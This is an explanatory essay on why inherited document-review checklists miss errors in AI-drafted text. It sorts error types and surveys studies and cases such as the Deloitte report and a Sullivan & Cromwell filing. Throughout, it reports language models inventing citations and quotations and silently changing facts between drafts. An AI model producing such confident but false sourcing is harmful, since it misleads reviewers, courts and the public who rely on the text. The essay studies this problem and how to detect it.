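# Review checklists built for human errors, and how to check AI-written text

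## What an inherited review checklist looks for

Before a government office, consultancy or journal publishes a document, someone other than the writer usually reviews it. The reviewer may be a colleague, manager, auditor or outside expert, and often works from a checklist so that different reviewers check roughly the same things. Organisations based these checklists on mistakes they had seen human writers make, such as adding up columns wrongly, mistyping dates, forgetting a required section or drawing a conclusion that their own figures do not support.

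An inherited review checklist is one that an organisation drew up before AI drafting, on the assumption that a person wrote the text. Many writers now draft with large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Their drafts can have correct sums, clean spelling and a full set of sections, but still cite a work that does not exist or credit a real work with a finding it does not contain. Whether a reviewer using an inherited checklist would catch these errors depends on what they can compare the draft with.

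An internal check compares the draft only with itself or with a template, while a source check compares it with a document outside it. Most of the familiar steps in reviewing a report or brief are internal. The reviewer re-adds the tables, checks that figures in the summary match those in the body, confirms that every required section is present, and corrects the spelling and format. A second person then signs off on the draft. The signature is evidence that someone looked at the draft, but its value depends on what they checked.

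### Three checklists, sorted

The Defense Contract Audit Agency (DCAA), which audits companies that sell to the US military, has a form that mixes both kinds of check. The *Independent Reference Review Checklist and Certification* (2011) has eleven yes-or-no items and is for an experienced auditor who took no part in the audit and does not work directly under the audit's supervisor.

| What the reviewer compares | Items on DCAA's form |
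|---|---|
| The report with itself | Freedom from jargon (8); a results section that addresses the audit's objectives and explains the results (10); correct arithmetic (11) |
| The audit file with its own plan and template | Audit steps, results, purpose and sources of each working paper, sampling, scope (1, 2, 3, 5, 7) |
| The report's conclusions with the audit file | Consistent conclusions throughout (4); an opinion that fits the testing (9) |
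| Every fact in the report with the audit file and, where appropriate, source documents | Item 6 |

Items 8, 10 and 11 are internal checks, and the five in the second row concern the order of the audit file more than the content of the report. Items 4 and 9 compare the report with working papers that the same team wrote, and those papers may be wrong too. Only item 6 is a full source check. It is by far the largest job on the form because it covers all the factual information in the report, yet it gets one tick box like every other item. The certificate that the reviewer signs after completing the checklist mentions only the arithmetic check by name.

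NHS Digital's *Quality Assuring Analytical Outputs*, from the English health service, is a checklist for data analysis and the code behind it, not for written text. Most of its more than a hundred items concern process or internal order, such as an approved commission, a quality-assurance log, readable code and automated tests. A few concern material from outside the analysis. The team validates all input data, confirms with the data's owners that it is fit for purpose and, if possible, keeps a register of where it came from. The last item is sign-off by reviewers and senior managers. No item requires a reviewer to open a cited publication and compare it with the text.

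NHS Digital took its framework from official guidance for the whole of British government. The Government Analysis Function has since revised that guidance in *The AQuA Book* (2025), which explains how to plan quality assurance and has no single tick list. Its firmest rule is that the assurer, who checks the work, must never be the analyst who did it, even on quick and simple jobs. Its three examples of assurance activities are testing by the analyst, peer review and "reconciliation of results to independent sources". The last is a source check, but it applies to the results of an analysis and does little to show whether a footnote is accurate.

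The word "verification" can mislead because it has more than one meaning. The Government Analysis Function uses it to mean confirming that an analysis meets its specified design requirements, and uses "validation" to mean confirming that the analysis suits its users and purpose. Under item 6 of the DCAA form, verifying a fact means tracing it to a record. An office could truthfully call a report verified in the first sense even if nobody had looked up any of its citations.

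### The human errors behind the lists

The psychologist James Reason supplied the usual terms for the errors that such checklists target. *Understanding adverse events* (Reason, 1995), a paper on safety in health care, separates failures of execution from failures of planning or problem solving. Slips and lapses are failures of execution, in which a person has a sound intention but does not carry it out. Mistakes are failures of planning or problem solving, in which the person does what they meant to do but the plan is wrong.

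Ireland's Health and Safety Authority, in *Reducing Errors and Non-Compliances*, illustrates a slip with a worker who moves a switch up when it should go down. The equivalent in a document is a transposed digit, such as a test statistic of 1.07 printed as 1.70. *(Errors in statistical tests)3* takes that example from an earlier critique of published statistics. A lapse is a failure of memory, as when an author corrects a figure in a table but forgets to correct it in the summary. An analyst who compares spending in 2015 with spending in 2025 without considering inflation makes a mistake, even though every number in the table may be copied correctly and every total may be right.

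The internal checks in an ordinary checklist suit slips and lapses well. Proofreading and re-adding catch slips, and a list of required sections catches lapses, such as a section the author forgot. Mistakes are harder to catch. The Flight Safety Foundation quotes Reason's view that they can go unnoticed for long periods, and that people may still argue about them once they are found. A template is little help in catching the mistake in the inflation example. That takes a reader who knows the subject, which is one reason organisations add peer review to their checklists.

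### How many errors reviewers find

Reviewers miss many errors even of these familiar kinds, especially those that look most like correct text. *Thinking is Bad* (2008), which summarizes earlier research on spreadsheets and other detailed work, reports that people get 95% to 98% of formulas right when they write them but do much worse when they look for errors. Proofreaders catch about 85% to 95% of misspellings that produce a non-word, such as "ther" for "there", but only about 70% of those that produce another real word. They catch a far smaller share of grammatical errors.

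Experimenters usually test spreadsheet inspection by planting known errors and counting how many an inspector finds. A person working alone finds 50% to 60% of them. In software inspection, one person finds 40% to 60% of errors and a group finds 70% to 80%, which is decent evidence for having a second reader. The people in all these studies examined every word, statement or formula, so skimming does not explain what they missed.

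Tests with planted errors can overstate how well a check works, however, because a check can do very well against the errors its designers had in mind and catch almost nothing else. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010) used 97 natural errors, which spreadsheet builders had made by accident. The 33 human inspectors found roughly half (the paper gives 56% in one sentence and 48% in the next). Two commercial error-checking tools flagged fewer than 1%, although such software had found 50% to 80% of planted errors in earlier studies. One likely reason is that the earlier experimenters had mostly planted errors of the sort the software was designed to find. Of the natural errors, 84% were planning errors, which were mistakes in the builder's thinking that left nothing for the software to flag. The comparison is not entirely fair to the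 tools, since the researchers did not formally test their other features, such as maps of how cells depend on one another.

Peer review at journals gives lower figures again. *Keep calm and carry on* describes an experiment in which researchers put nine major and five minor errors into each of three medical papers and sent them to more than 600 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a British medical journal. Between 418 and 522 people reviewed each paper. On average they found between 2.58 and 3 of the nine major errors, and nearly a quarter of reviewers found one or none, according to *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance*. They would probably have found more if they had been searching mainly for errors, but a peer reviewer's main task is to advise an editor on whether to publish. That difference is a weaker explanation for the result of an earlier experiment with a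 fictitious manuscript, which *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers* recounts. In that experiment, 68% of reviewers did not realise that the paper's results failed to support its conclusions, although they could have seen this without any outside document.

### What a reviewer could take for granted

Organisations could live with detection rates like these partly because a reviewer could assume a few things about the writer.

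One assumption behind these checklists was that the writer had seen the sources. People who cite a report have usually opened it, so reviewers could treat a reference list as fair evidence of reading and check only its format. This was never quite safe, because some authors copy references from other people's bibliographies without reading the works. But even a copied reference usually leads back to a real publication that somebody had seen.

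Reviewers also assumed that careless work looks careless. People who rush their research often rush their typing too, so typos and mismatched figures are a reason to look harder. A tidy draft is weaker evidence that the research was careful, and reviewers had some warning of this well before chatbots. *The Peer Review Process* recounts how students wrote SCIgen, a program that generates nonsense papers, and how papers of this kind ended up in peer-reviewed journals.

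The remaining assumption was that errors leave a trace on the page. A wrong total doesn't match the column above it. The statistic misprinted as 1.70 would no longer fit the probability value that authors normally print beside it, so a reader who recalculated could spot the error. *(Errors in statistical tests)3* gives a more worrying example, a relative risk (how many times likelier an outcome is in one group than in another) with the same two digits swapped. A paper may report dozens of such estimates, and a policy analyst might later use the misprinted one. Ordinary peer review would probably miss it, because reviewers seldom have the data or the code, or the time to use them.

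All of these assumptions had exceptions when people did the writing, but they were reliable enough to use because the exceptions seldom occurred together. A language model can produce them together, by writing clean prose with no visible mistakes that cites a source nobody has read.

### Practices that trace each statement to its source

Some reviewers never relied on the writer in this way. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, has long had its staff trace the text of a report to evidence. GAO's *The Rigorous Process for Producing Fact Based Information* (2019) describes two steps, called indexing and referencing. In indexing, the team that wrote the draft links every sentence to the evidence for it. In referencing, an analyst who did not work on the report follows each link, judges whether the evidence is credible and sufficient for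 what the sentence states, and approves or rejects the sentence. Referencing takes place after supervisors and subject experts have finished their reviews (GAO, 2025), so it adds to expert review rather than replacing it.

GAO's *Government Auditing Standards* (2024), known as the Yellow Book, also describes an accurate report as one whose key facts, figures and findings are traceable to the audit evidence. Its definition of referencing matches the one on DCAA's 2011 form almost word for word. But the Yellow Book offers referencing as one way to achieve accuracy and does not require it, so readers can't assume that anyone did the tracing just because a report says the audit followed the standards.

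Outside government, magazine fact-checkers and law-review editors do similar work. At a magazine with a checking department, someone other than the writer confirms each statement in the article from a document, a recording or a call to the person concerned. At American law reviews, student editors do "cite-checking", in which they obtain the works in the footnotes, correct the citation details, and read the cited passage to see whether it supports the sentence.

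Each of these practices requires the checker to have the source in hand, so a reference to a nonexistent work stops the process. It is less certain how many subtler errors the checkers catch. GAO's accounts of referencing are the agency's own descriptions of its procedure and include no detection rate, and a referencer who weighs evidence all day is presumably as fallible as other human inspectors. The design is still sound, so the mismatch with AI drafting concerns inherited checklists made up mainly of internal checks. An office that already does full referencing has much less to change.

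### A 40-page brief

Suppose a hypothetical 40-page policy brief has 60 references and 150 factual claims, which are statements a reader could look up and find to be right or wrong, such as a date, a sum of money, or a result credited to a study. That is just under four claims a page. If every claim carried one citation, each reference would support two and a half claims on average. In practice, a few works would support many claims, and some claims would have no citation.

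Suppose a 40-page report with 60 references has correct sums, clean spelling and all its sections. A reviewer whose checklist covers only the report itself would read it, re-add the tables, confirm that the references follow the house format, and sign without opening any of the 60 works. A referencer at GAO would have to make at least 150 comparisons between a claim and its evidence. Item 6 on the DCAA form would cover all 150 with a single yes or no.

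## How errors in AI drafts differ from human errors

If the writer of the 40-page brief drafted it with a language model, a reviewer may not be able to notice its errors just by reading it. It therefore helps to sort the errors by what the reviewer has to do to find them.

### Eight errors and the work of finding them

A fabricated citation is the quickest error to find, because the reviewer only has to search for the title. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) gives the example of a citation to an article on avatars in virtual environments by "John Smith and Jane Doe". The journal is real, but the cited volume contains no such article. Models also invent web addresses.

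A hybrid citation takes longer to check because a search may turn up a similar work, so the reviewer has to compare the authors, title, journal and year one by one. For example, a paper in a dental journal cited the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac for a work with a title much like that of one of his preprints. The reference named *Nature* as the journal, but Cabanac had never formally published the preprint, and the identifier did not lead to it. Naddaf and Quill (2026) report in *The Growing Problem of Hallucinated Citations* that a co-author of the dental paper traced the reference to a language model's suggestion.

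A reviewer who only checks that a link opens will miss one that leads to the wrong paper. In one of Ansari's examples, the identifier for a reference on machine learning opens a real preprint with a different title and different authors. To catch this, the reviewer has to compare the title on the page with the title in the reference.

To catch an invented quotation, a reviewer has to search the source for the exact words. In *How AI introduces errors into your documents*, Ehrlich (2026), an American appellate lawyer, describes nearly filing one. His brief cited the same case three times. The first two mentions were accurate and he had checked them, but the third put quotation marks around a sentence that the model had written. The sentence summed up the decision correctly, which made the false quotation harder to notice.

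To catch a real source that does not support the claim, a reviewer has to read enough of the source to know what it found. One medical article claimed that immediate memory span is intact in Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, but cited sources that never mentioned the syndrome. A misstatement that is closer to its source takes slower reading to catch. Another article referred to "42 patients" where the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) takes both examples from an early study of medical journals, so people made these errors without AI. Ehrlich finds the same fault in AI-drafted legal briefs, which may cite a real case for a rule that the case does not contain.

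The remaining two errors, uncited claims and omissions, leave the reviewer with no reference to follow. If the brief states without a citation that most local councils now use a certain kind of software, the reviewer has to find a source or ask the writer for one. To find an omission, the reviewer has to read material that the draft does not mention. Ehrlich describes lawyers who ask a model for a case that supports a proposition, receive one and stop looking, so their brief never addresses opposing cases.

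### Why the text reads so well

*Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) traces invented facts to training. A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text before it, which favours what is likely over what is true. Developers later adjust the model using people's ratings of its answers, and this can make invention more common if raters score confident answers above "I don't know".

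References suit this process because their parts follow strong patterns. Naddaf and Quill examine an AI-generated reference for a 2022 review of single-session treatments in mental health. Every part of it would look familiar to a specialist. The first author listed publishes on that subject and has published with both co-authors before. The volume number fits the year, and the page range fits the volume. The DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers assign to a paper, begins like others from the same journal but leads nowhere.

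The model also generates new text when it revises a draft, instead of copying the old text. Ehrlich warns that a date, a contract's value or even the identity of the plaintiff can change between versions without being marked. He used to proofread by looking for things that seemed wrong, which worked because he had found the sources himself and roughly knew where each sentence came from. An AI draft looks the same on the page, but he no longer knows where its sentences came from.

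Asking a model for references also seems to affect whether it invents them. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) tested ten commercial models and found no formal citations in 3,030 answers to prompts that did not request any. It concludes that the request to cite triggers the fabrication. This is partly true by definition, since a model that gives no references cannot invent one, and it does not apply to claims without a citation. But it suggests that asking a model to add references to a finished text is risky.

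Tools that search a database before answering reduce the problem but do not remove it. Ehrlich thinks legal research products that work this way are less likely to invent cases but can still misdescribe or misquote the real ones they retrieve. If he is right, drafts made with better tools will contain fewer fabricated citations and a larger share of errors that reviewers can find only by reading the source.

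### A hundred false references at one conference

Ansari sorted 100 false references from papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI research conference. The list came from GPTZero, which makes AI-detection software. GPTZero's tool scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 accepted papers, and its staff checked the references the tool flagged. They judged 100 references, in 53 papers, to be probably invented. Three to five expert reviewers had read each paper.

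Ansari found that 66 of the references were wholly invented and 27 mixed real and invented details. Four had an identifier that led to an unrelated paper. Two contained placeholder text, such as an author called "Firstname Lastname", and one had an invented title that suited the field and the researcher named.

The paper most emphasizes another result, that all 100 references showed "compound" failures, meaning more than one kind of fault. The coding procedure guaranteed this, because Ansari gave every reference both a primary and a secondary category. The secondary counts (63, 29, 4, 3 and 1) add up to 100. The categories also overlap. A wholly invented citation must have an invented title, and the most common secondary category was an invented title that sounds right for the field. Because Ansari coded the references alone, there is also no way to tell how often another reader would agree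 on which were "wholly invented" and which were "hybrid".

In about a third of the sample, the reference's identifier led to a real but unrelated paper. This was the primary fault in 4 references and the secondary fault in 29. A reviewer who checked only that the links opened would have accepted these references.

The split between 66 and 27 does not describe AI errors in general. GPTZero's tool flags references it cannot verify, so, as Ansari acknowledges, the sample would miss real papers cited for findings they don't contain. It is also uncertain whether a model invented all 100 references. Ansari found one of them in the first version of another group's preprint, and that group later corrected the reference. A model may have picked it up from the preprint in training, or the NeurIPS authors may have copied it, as people did with references long before chatbots.

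### How common fabricated citations have become

Two much larger studies from 2026 give an idea of the scale. *AI hallucinations are infiltrating expert work* (Bove, 2026) reports that Maxim Topaz, who works on AI in health care at Columbia University, began one of them after an AI tool put a fabricated source into his own paper and the journal queried it. Topaz and his colleagues checked 97.1 million references in PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical papers, and published the results in *The Lancet*. Their software used each reference's identifier to look up its record, then compared that record with the details printed in the paper. If the two did not match, it searched four databases for the cited work.

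CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), a report from a news service at the University of Minnesota, describes a review that found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from about one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026.

These figures are probably too low. The system's precision was 91%, so about 9% of the references it flagged as fabricated were false alarms. But according to Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026), the team did not estimate how many fabricated references the system missed. The team also excluded references without a PubMed identifier. Because a nonexistent work has no identifier of its own, a fabricated reference could enter the audit only if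 it carried a wrong one.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked references by title, without relying on identifiers. They took 111 million references from PubMed Central and three repositories of preprints and working papers: arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computing), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social science and law). They counted the titles that they could not match to any known work. Some real titles always fail to match because of garbled text or gaps in the databases, so the researchers used the failure rate from before chatbots as a baseline and attributed only the excess to AI invention.

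By August 2025, the excess of non-existent references was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central. The projected total for 2025 is about 147,000 non-existent references across the four collections. These were spread thinly across papers, and the number of papers with a few of them grew much faster than the number with mostly false reference lists. A reviewer who samples two or three references could therefore easily miss a non-existent one.

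The two studies' estimates differ widely for PubMed Central, the only collection both examined. Topaz's team found 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in the last quarter of 2025. Papers in that audit had about 51 references each, so the rate is roughly one in 10,000 references. Zhao and colleagues estimated 27 in 10,000 for August. Much of the gap probably comes from references without identifiers, which Topaz's team excluded. Some may come from real but obscure works that Zhao's team could not match. Both studies show the same direction of change, but the level remains uncertain by more than a factor of ten.

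Neither study proves that AI wrote any particular reference. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) gives the same caution about both. Topaz and colleagues name deliberate misconduct and paper mills (businesses that sell fraudulent or low-quality manuscripts) as other possible causes. Zhao and colleagues estimated an excess across millions of references, so their figure cannot identify the invented ones. Still, the pattern fits AI better than the alternatives. The steepest rise began in mid-2024, and the arXiv subfields with more signs of AI-assisted writing also had more non-existent references (correlation 0.44).

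### What people got wrong before AI

Medical authors made many errors with their sources before they had chatbots. Topaz and colleagues give the usual figure, that about one reference in four contains an error. It probably comes from *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*, where Jergas and Baethge (2015) estimated an error rate of 25.4%. They counted claims that the cited source did not properly support, which are the unsupported claims and misstatements described above, rather than misspelt names or wrong page numbers.

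One in four is too high, though, because many of the earlier studies divided the number of wrong claims by the number of references. They should have divided by the number of claims, since a paper may cite the same work for several claims. *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles* corrected this and found an error rate of 14.5%. Baethge and Jergas have since updated their own review, with a similar correction, to cover 46 studies and about 32,000 claims. They now put the error rate at 16.9%, or about one claim in six. Serious errors, in which the source does not support the claim at all, occur in 8.0% of claims.

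These estimates are rough because rates differ widely between studies and the coders had to use judgement. Many of the studies also counted citing a review article instead of the original source as an error, which some editors would forgive. But Baethge and Jergas found no improvement since the 1980s, when this research began. None of the studies they reviewed measured how often authors left out a needed citation.

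If the brief had been written without AI and its 150 claims were wrong at the medical rate, it would contain about 25 errors, 12 of them serious. The reviewer who opened none of the 60 sources would miss nearly all of these errors. Fabricated citations are much rarer in published work. Even at the SSRN rate, the highest that Zhao and colleagues found, a list of 60 references would contain about one fabricated citation.

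A reviewer should, however, expect more than one bad reference in an AI draft. The published rates are averages across papers written with and without AI, and authors and editors had already had a chance to remove the worst references. Naddaf and Quill describe an experiment in which researchers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, write six literature reviews. Nearly 20% of the 176 references were fabricated, and 45% of the rest contained errors. Newer models may do better, but Zhao and colleagues found that the rate in published papers had not levelled off when their data ended in 2025.

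People made unsupported claims before AI did, and there is no good evidence here that AI makes them more or less often. The clearest change is in fabricated citations. Careful authors almost never produced them, but a model can now put one in an otherwise careful paper.

### Telling human and machine errors apart

Readers often can't tell from a faulty reference who or what made the mistake. *Testing Our Foundations* (Denny, Barbre and colleagues, 2027) shows how much work it takes even to try. The study, released in September 2026 ahead of a February 2027 conference, began with 113,588 references from computing-education papers published since 2021. The researchers used software to compare these with the records of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which publishes many of the field's papers. They then took the references whose title matched a record but whose listed authors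 did not, removed the false matches, and sorted the remaining 828 by hand.

Most of the 828 cases were harmless. In 229, the printed reference was correct and the error was in the ACM's data, which for example split the surname Chesñevar in two. Another 188 were acceptable variants, and 150 were committee reports, which people cite in many ways. Most of the 225 with a real error in the author list were missing names. One left out the second and third of six authors, which looks like a copying error, although a language model could have done the same.

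The team added 239 references whose titles a database search had failed to match, bringing the total to 464 suspects. They counted a reference as hallucinated only if repeated searches found no valid matching publication and it contained details they could show to be false. Thirty references, in 14 papers, met that test. Thirteen were wholly invented and 17 were hybrids, including one with a real title, conference and DOI that listed three well-known researchers who had not written the paper. People who know the field spent many hours checking the suspects and confirmed about one in 15.

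All 30 references came from papers published in 2025 or 2026, which suggests AI involvement, but the researchers had no record of how the authors had produced them. A strict test also misses machine errors that look human, such as a dropped author. The sample is small enough for one careless paper to affect the results, and a single paper contained seven of the 30. Most of the 30 were hybrids, whereas in Ansari's sample wholly invented references outnumbered hybrids by more than two to one. The search method probably accounts for some of the difference, because Denny and colleagues looked for real titles with the wrong authors.

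*Nature*'s news team had the same difficulty. Naddaf and Quill report that a company's software ranked more than 4,000 publications from 2025 by how suspicious their references were, and the journalists checked the top 100 by hand. They found at least one apparently non-existent reference in 65 and cleared 22. They could not settle the other 13, some of which had mistakes that a person could plausibly have made.

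*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* trained a classifier to spot fabricated references from their wording alone, and it worked fairly well even on references from models not used in training. The main sign of fabrication was a shorter author list. But missing authors were also the most common fault in the author lists that Denny and colleagues examined, and many of those omissions were probably human slips. A reviewer who relied on short author lists would therefore wrongly accuse many people of fabricating references.

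The source of an error can also be unclear in ordinary prose. One sentence in CIDRAP's report on the *Lancet* audit says that 91% of "2,564 papers affected" had one or two fabricated references, while 246 had at least three. The audit found 2,810 affected papers, and 2,564 is 91% of that total, so the sentence presents part of the total as the whole. Nothing on the page shows whether a person or a program mixed up the numbers. A reviewer could catch the mistake by adding 2,564 to 246 and comparing the sum with the total a few lines earlier. Every inherited checklist contains this sort of internal check.

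### Which check could reveal which error

The old checklist items are still useful because AI drafts, like human drafts, get figures wrong and leave out facts. If a model changes a contract's value on page 3 but not on page 30, a consistency check will expose the change. If it changes the value on both pages, the reviewer has to check the draft against the contract. Similarly, a list of required sections will reveal a missing section on costs, but not a missing fact within that section.

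The table shows which of the errors described above each common checklist item, and each of the two source checks, would reveal. "Perhaps" means the check would reveal the error only in some cases. For instance, proofreading the reference list could catch a fabricated citation that still contains the placeholder "Firstname Lastname", but not one with a plausible name. The marks are based on what each check compares, not on measured detection rates.

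| Error | Sums and consistency | Required sections | Spelling and format | Expert reads the draft | Existence check | Support check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong total, or figures that disagree | Yes | No | No | Perhaps | No | Perhaps |
| Missing section | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Fabricated citation | No | No | Perhaps | Perhaps | Yes | Yes |
| Hybrid citation | No | No | No | Perhaps | Yes | Perhaps |
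| Working link to the wrong paper | No | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Invented quotation | No | No | No | Perhaps | No | Yes |
| Real source that does not support the claim | No | No | No | Perhaps | No | Yes |
| Misstatement | Perhaps | No | No | Perhaps | No | Yes |
| Uncited claim | No | No | Perhaps | Perhaps | No | No |
| Omitted fact | No | No | No | Perhaps | No | Perhaps |

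## How faulty AI drafts passed review, and what institutions changed

Several reports, papers and court filings went through a review before anyone noticed that they cited invented or misdescribed sources. The reviewers may have had no step that could find the error, they may have had one and skipped it, or everyone may have assumed that somebody else was checking the sources. The right fix depends on the cause, because an office whose reviewers already skip steps will gain little from a longer checklist.

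### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

Two Australian government departments have released letters and emails that give an unusually full record of one such review. In December 2024 the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) hired the consultancy Deloitte to examine the Targeted Compliance Framework, an IT system that automates penalties for jobseekers. On 1 July 2025, three days before the final report was due, an official sent Deloitte a list of twelve "initial formatting issues with the footnotes and references". Nine were broken web links and three concerned page numbers. Under the timetable, the department had until the end of the next day to send any other comments.

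The department's staff had therefore clicked on at least some of the footnotes, which is more than many inherited checklists require. But clicking on links could not expose the worst errors. On five pages, the report cited a nonexistent book about welfare and the rule of law, attributed to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford. The reference gave a publisher and a year, as references to printed books do, but no web address, so there was no link to test. The department may have sent more comments after this first list, but the published report still cited the book.

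An academic who works on welfare noticed the errors and contacted a journalist. Storyboard18's *Deloitte to repay Australian govt over flawed $440,000 report aided by AI* (2025) credits Christopher Rudge with identifying them as AI hallucinations. On 22 August, the journalist asked the department about two invented books attributed to Crawford, who had confirmed that she wrote neither, and an article attributed to Carolyn Adams that also seemed not to exist.

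The enquiry covered a hybrid citation, in which the report cited a real article by Terry Carney under a false title. The claim it was attached to was also unsupported, because Deloitte used the article to back a principle of software design, while Carney argues in it against excessive conditions on welfare payments.

Five days later the journalist sent a second list, about the report's account of a court case, *Amato v Commonwealth*. The report attributed two quoted sentences to paragraphs 25 and 26 of the judge's orders, but the orders have no such paragraphs and don't contain the quotation. In three places the report also gave the case the citation of an unrelated migration case.

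Deloitte explained the errors in a letter of 2 September, which the Department of Finance has released. Its team had used AI tools for two "publishing related tasks" after finishing the review. One was to shorten a summary of the *Amato* case. The other was to complete citations in the house style, using the team's source list and draft citations. If this account is right, the errors entered during a step that most offices would call formatting, and a reviewer who had checked every reference before then would have missed them.

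Deloitte already had a rule requiring staff to review AI output against the source materials, and it had trained the whole team to do so. According to the September letter, staff did review the output, but they corrected only some of the errors. Six weeks later, however, the firm's chief executive wrote in Deloitte's *Apology* (2025) that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". The later account is easier to believe, at least for the invented books, because anyone who had tried to check those references against their sources would have found that the books did not exist.

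In a letter of 8 September, DEWR asked Deloitte to repay the final instalment of the contract, $97,587.11 including tax. The Finance Department told a Senate hearing in October that Deloitte had refunded $97,587, according to a press release from the Greens (2025), an Australian political party. This was about 22% of the $440,000 contract. Ansari rounds the refund to A$98,000.

The papers DEWR released also include a register from a later check of every reference. For one of the two documents Deloitte had delivered, the first 45 entries cover 44 footnotes, and the checkers marked 13 of them "Review required". They could not find four of the sources, and other entries had the wrong date, parliamentary committee or author's name. The register has columns for the reference, the finding and a link, but none for the sentence that the footnote supports. It records a check that the sources exist,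 so Carney's article would have passed once somebody had corrected its title.

Deloitte's chief risk officer directed a separate review, and the firm delivered corrected versions on 26 September. The web page for DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) lists a further corrected version dated 3 February 2026 but does not describe the corrections.

### Sullivan & Cromwell's court filing

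A lawyer who signs a filing in a US federal court vouches that its legal arguments have a proper basis, so checking citations was part of the job long before AI. Law firms are therefore a good test of whether a rule that requires checking is enough.

On 9 April 2026 Sullivan & Cromwell, a large New York firm that advises OpenAI, filed an emergency motion in the bankruptcy case of Prince Global Holdings. Nine days later one of its partners, Andrew Dietderich, wrote to the judge to apologise for errors that included AI hallucinations. His letter, *In re Prince Global Holdings Limited, et al* (Sullivan & Cromwell, 2026), describes two separate safeguards.

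One safeguard was the firm's AI policy, which requires lawyers to check independently every citation and answer they get from an AI program. They can use the tools only after completing two training modules, which include the instruction to "trust nothing and verify everything". Dietderich wrote that the people who prepared the motion had not followed the policy. The other safeguard was the firm's ordinary review of legal citations, which missed the AI errors as well as others that people seem to have made.

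The letter does not make clear whether someone did the ordinary review badly or no one did it. Bloomberg Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Apologizes to Judge for AI Hallucinations* (2026) reports that the firm declined to comment. Another law firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, had alerted Sullivan & Cromwell to the errors. Dietderich did not explain how Boies Schiller found them, but an opponent in court has a strong reason to look up the cases in a motion, perhaps stronger than that of a colleague working to the same deadline.

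The letter corrects 42 paragraphs and notes in six documents, half of them in the motion. Many of the corrections are small, such as a wrong page number. Others fix errors that would have misled the judge about a case. The motion quoted one decision as describing conduct that had "obscured the disposition of estate assets", and the firm had to replace those words. According to the motion, another court had granted discovery (access to an opponent's evidence), but the corrected text refers only to whether someone had properly served a subpoena. Many of the corrected citations still name the same case, so a reviewer who confirmed only that each case existed would have missed the errors.

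Dietderich believed that AI had caused none of the errors in the firm's other filings. *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency ‘Please Don’t Sanction Us For All These* (2026), a commentary on the legal news site Above the Law, agrees about the errors in citations of human rights reports and calls them simple human mistakes. But AI may have caused some of them. One declaration cited reports by Amnesty International and the United Nations with the right main title and the wrong subtitle. A person copying from notes could have made these errors, but they also fit the pattern of a hybrid citation.

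Above the Law also describes how the manual check is supposed to work. A junior lawyer prints the cases and compares them with the filing line by line, then a more senior colleague does the same. The commentary suggests that people edit less thoroughly when software has done more of the drafting. This is plausible, but the letter contains no evidence for it, and tired lawyers also missed errors before AI.

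### Peer review at AI conferences

NeurIPS 2025 received 21,575 submissions. Three to five experts reviewed each paper, but they let through 100 false references that GPTZero later found, including 13 in a single paper. Some of these references contained placeholder text, which the reviewers could have noticed without a search.

Ansari concludes that checking citations is not part of a reviewer's normal work at leading conferences. This is inferred from the result, and reviewers could instead have been told to check and ignored the instruction. But conference review forms typically ask whether the method is sound, the result is new and the explanation is clear, and a reviewer can answer those questions without looking up any references.

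Older papers support the same conclusion. For *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) checked 2.2 million references in 56,381 papers from eight conferences on AI and computer security, including NeurIPS. They counted a reference as invalid if its title was wrong or they could not trace the work. Each year from 2020 to 2024, between 0.76% and 0.98% of papers had at least one invalid reference. The share rose to 1.61% in 2025. The earliest of these papers came before ChatGPT, so reviewers were already missing bad references when people made nearly all of them. The rise in 2025 suggests that AI made an existing problem worse, although the researchers could not prove that AI caused the increase.

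Their most common invalid reference also shows how an error can spread when nobody feels responsible for it. Sixteen papers cited the same study under the same wrong title. Xu and colleagues traced the title to the "cite" button on OpenReview, a website where conferences manage peer review. The researchers who cited the study apparently trusted the button or copied from someone who had, and none of their reviewers corrected the title.

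Reviewers sometimes catch invented references. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) mentions a paper that was withdrawn from ICLR, another AI conference, after reviewers spotted its AI-generated references. But this seems to depend on the individual reviewer. GPTZero found more than 50 other invented references in papers under review for ICLR 2026, and reviewers had given some of these papers an average score of 8 out of 10.

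### What reviewers say they do

The widely quoted figure that 77% of reviewers do not check references thoroughly comes from a survey in the same paper by Xu and colleagues. The survey received 94 valid responses from researchers, but only 30 people answered the questions for reviewers, and 23 of them said they did not check references thoroughly. With so few people, the true share among similar reviewers could be from about 59% to 88%.

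The respondents were also partly self-selected. The team posted the survey on social media and emailed 300 people from the programme committees and author lists of leading conferences. People interested in false citations were probably more likely to reply. But reviewers have a reason to exaggerate how careful they are, so the real share who don't check references thoroughly could be higher than 77%. The word "thoroughly" is also ambiguous, because a reviewer who looks up two references out of 50 might answer either way.

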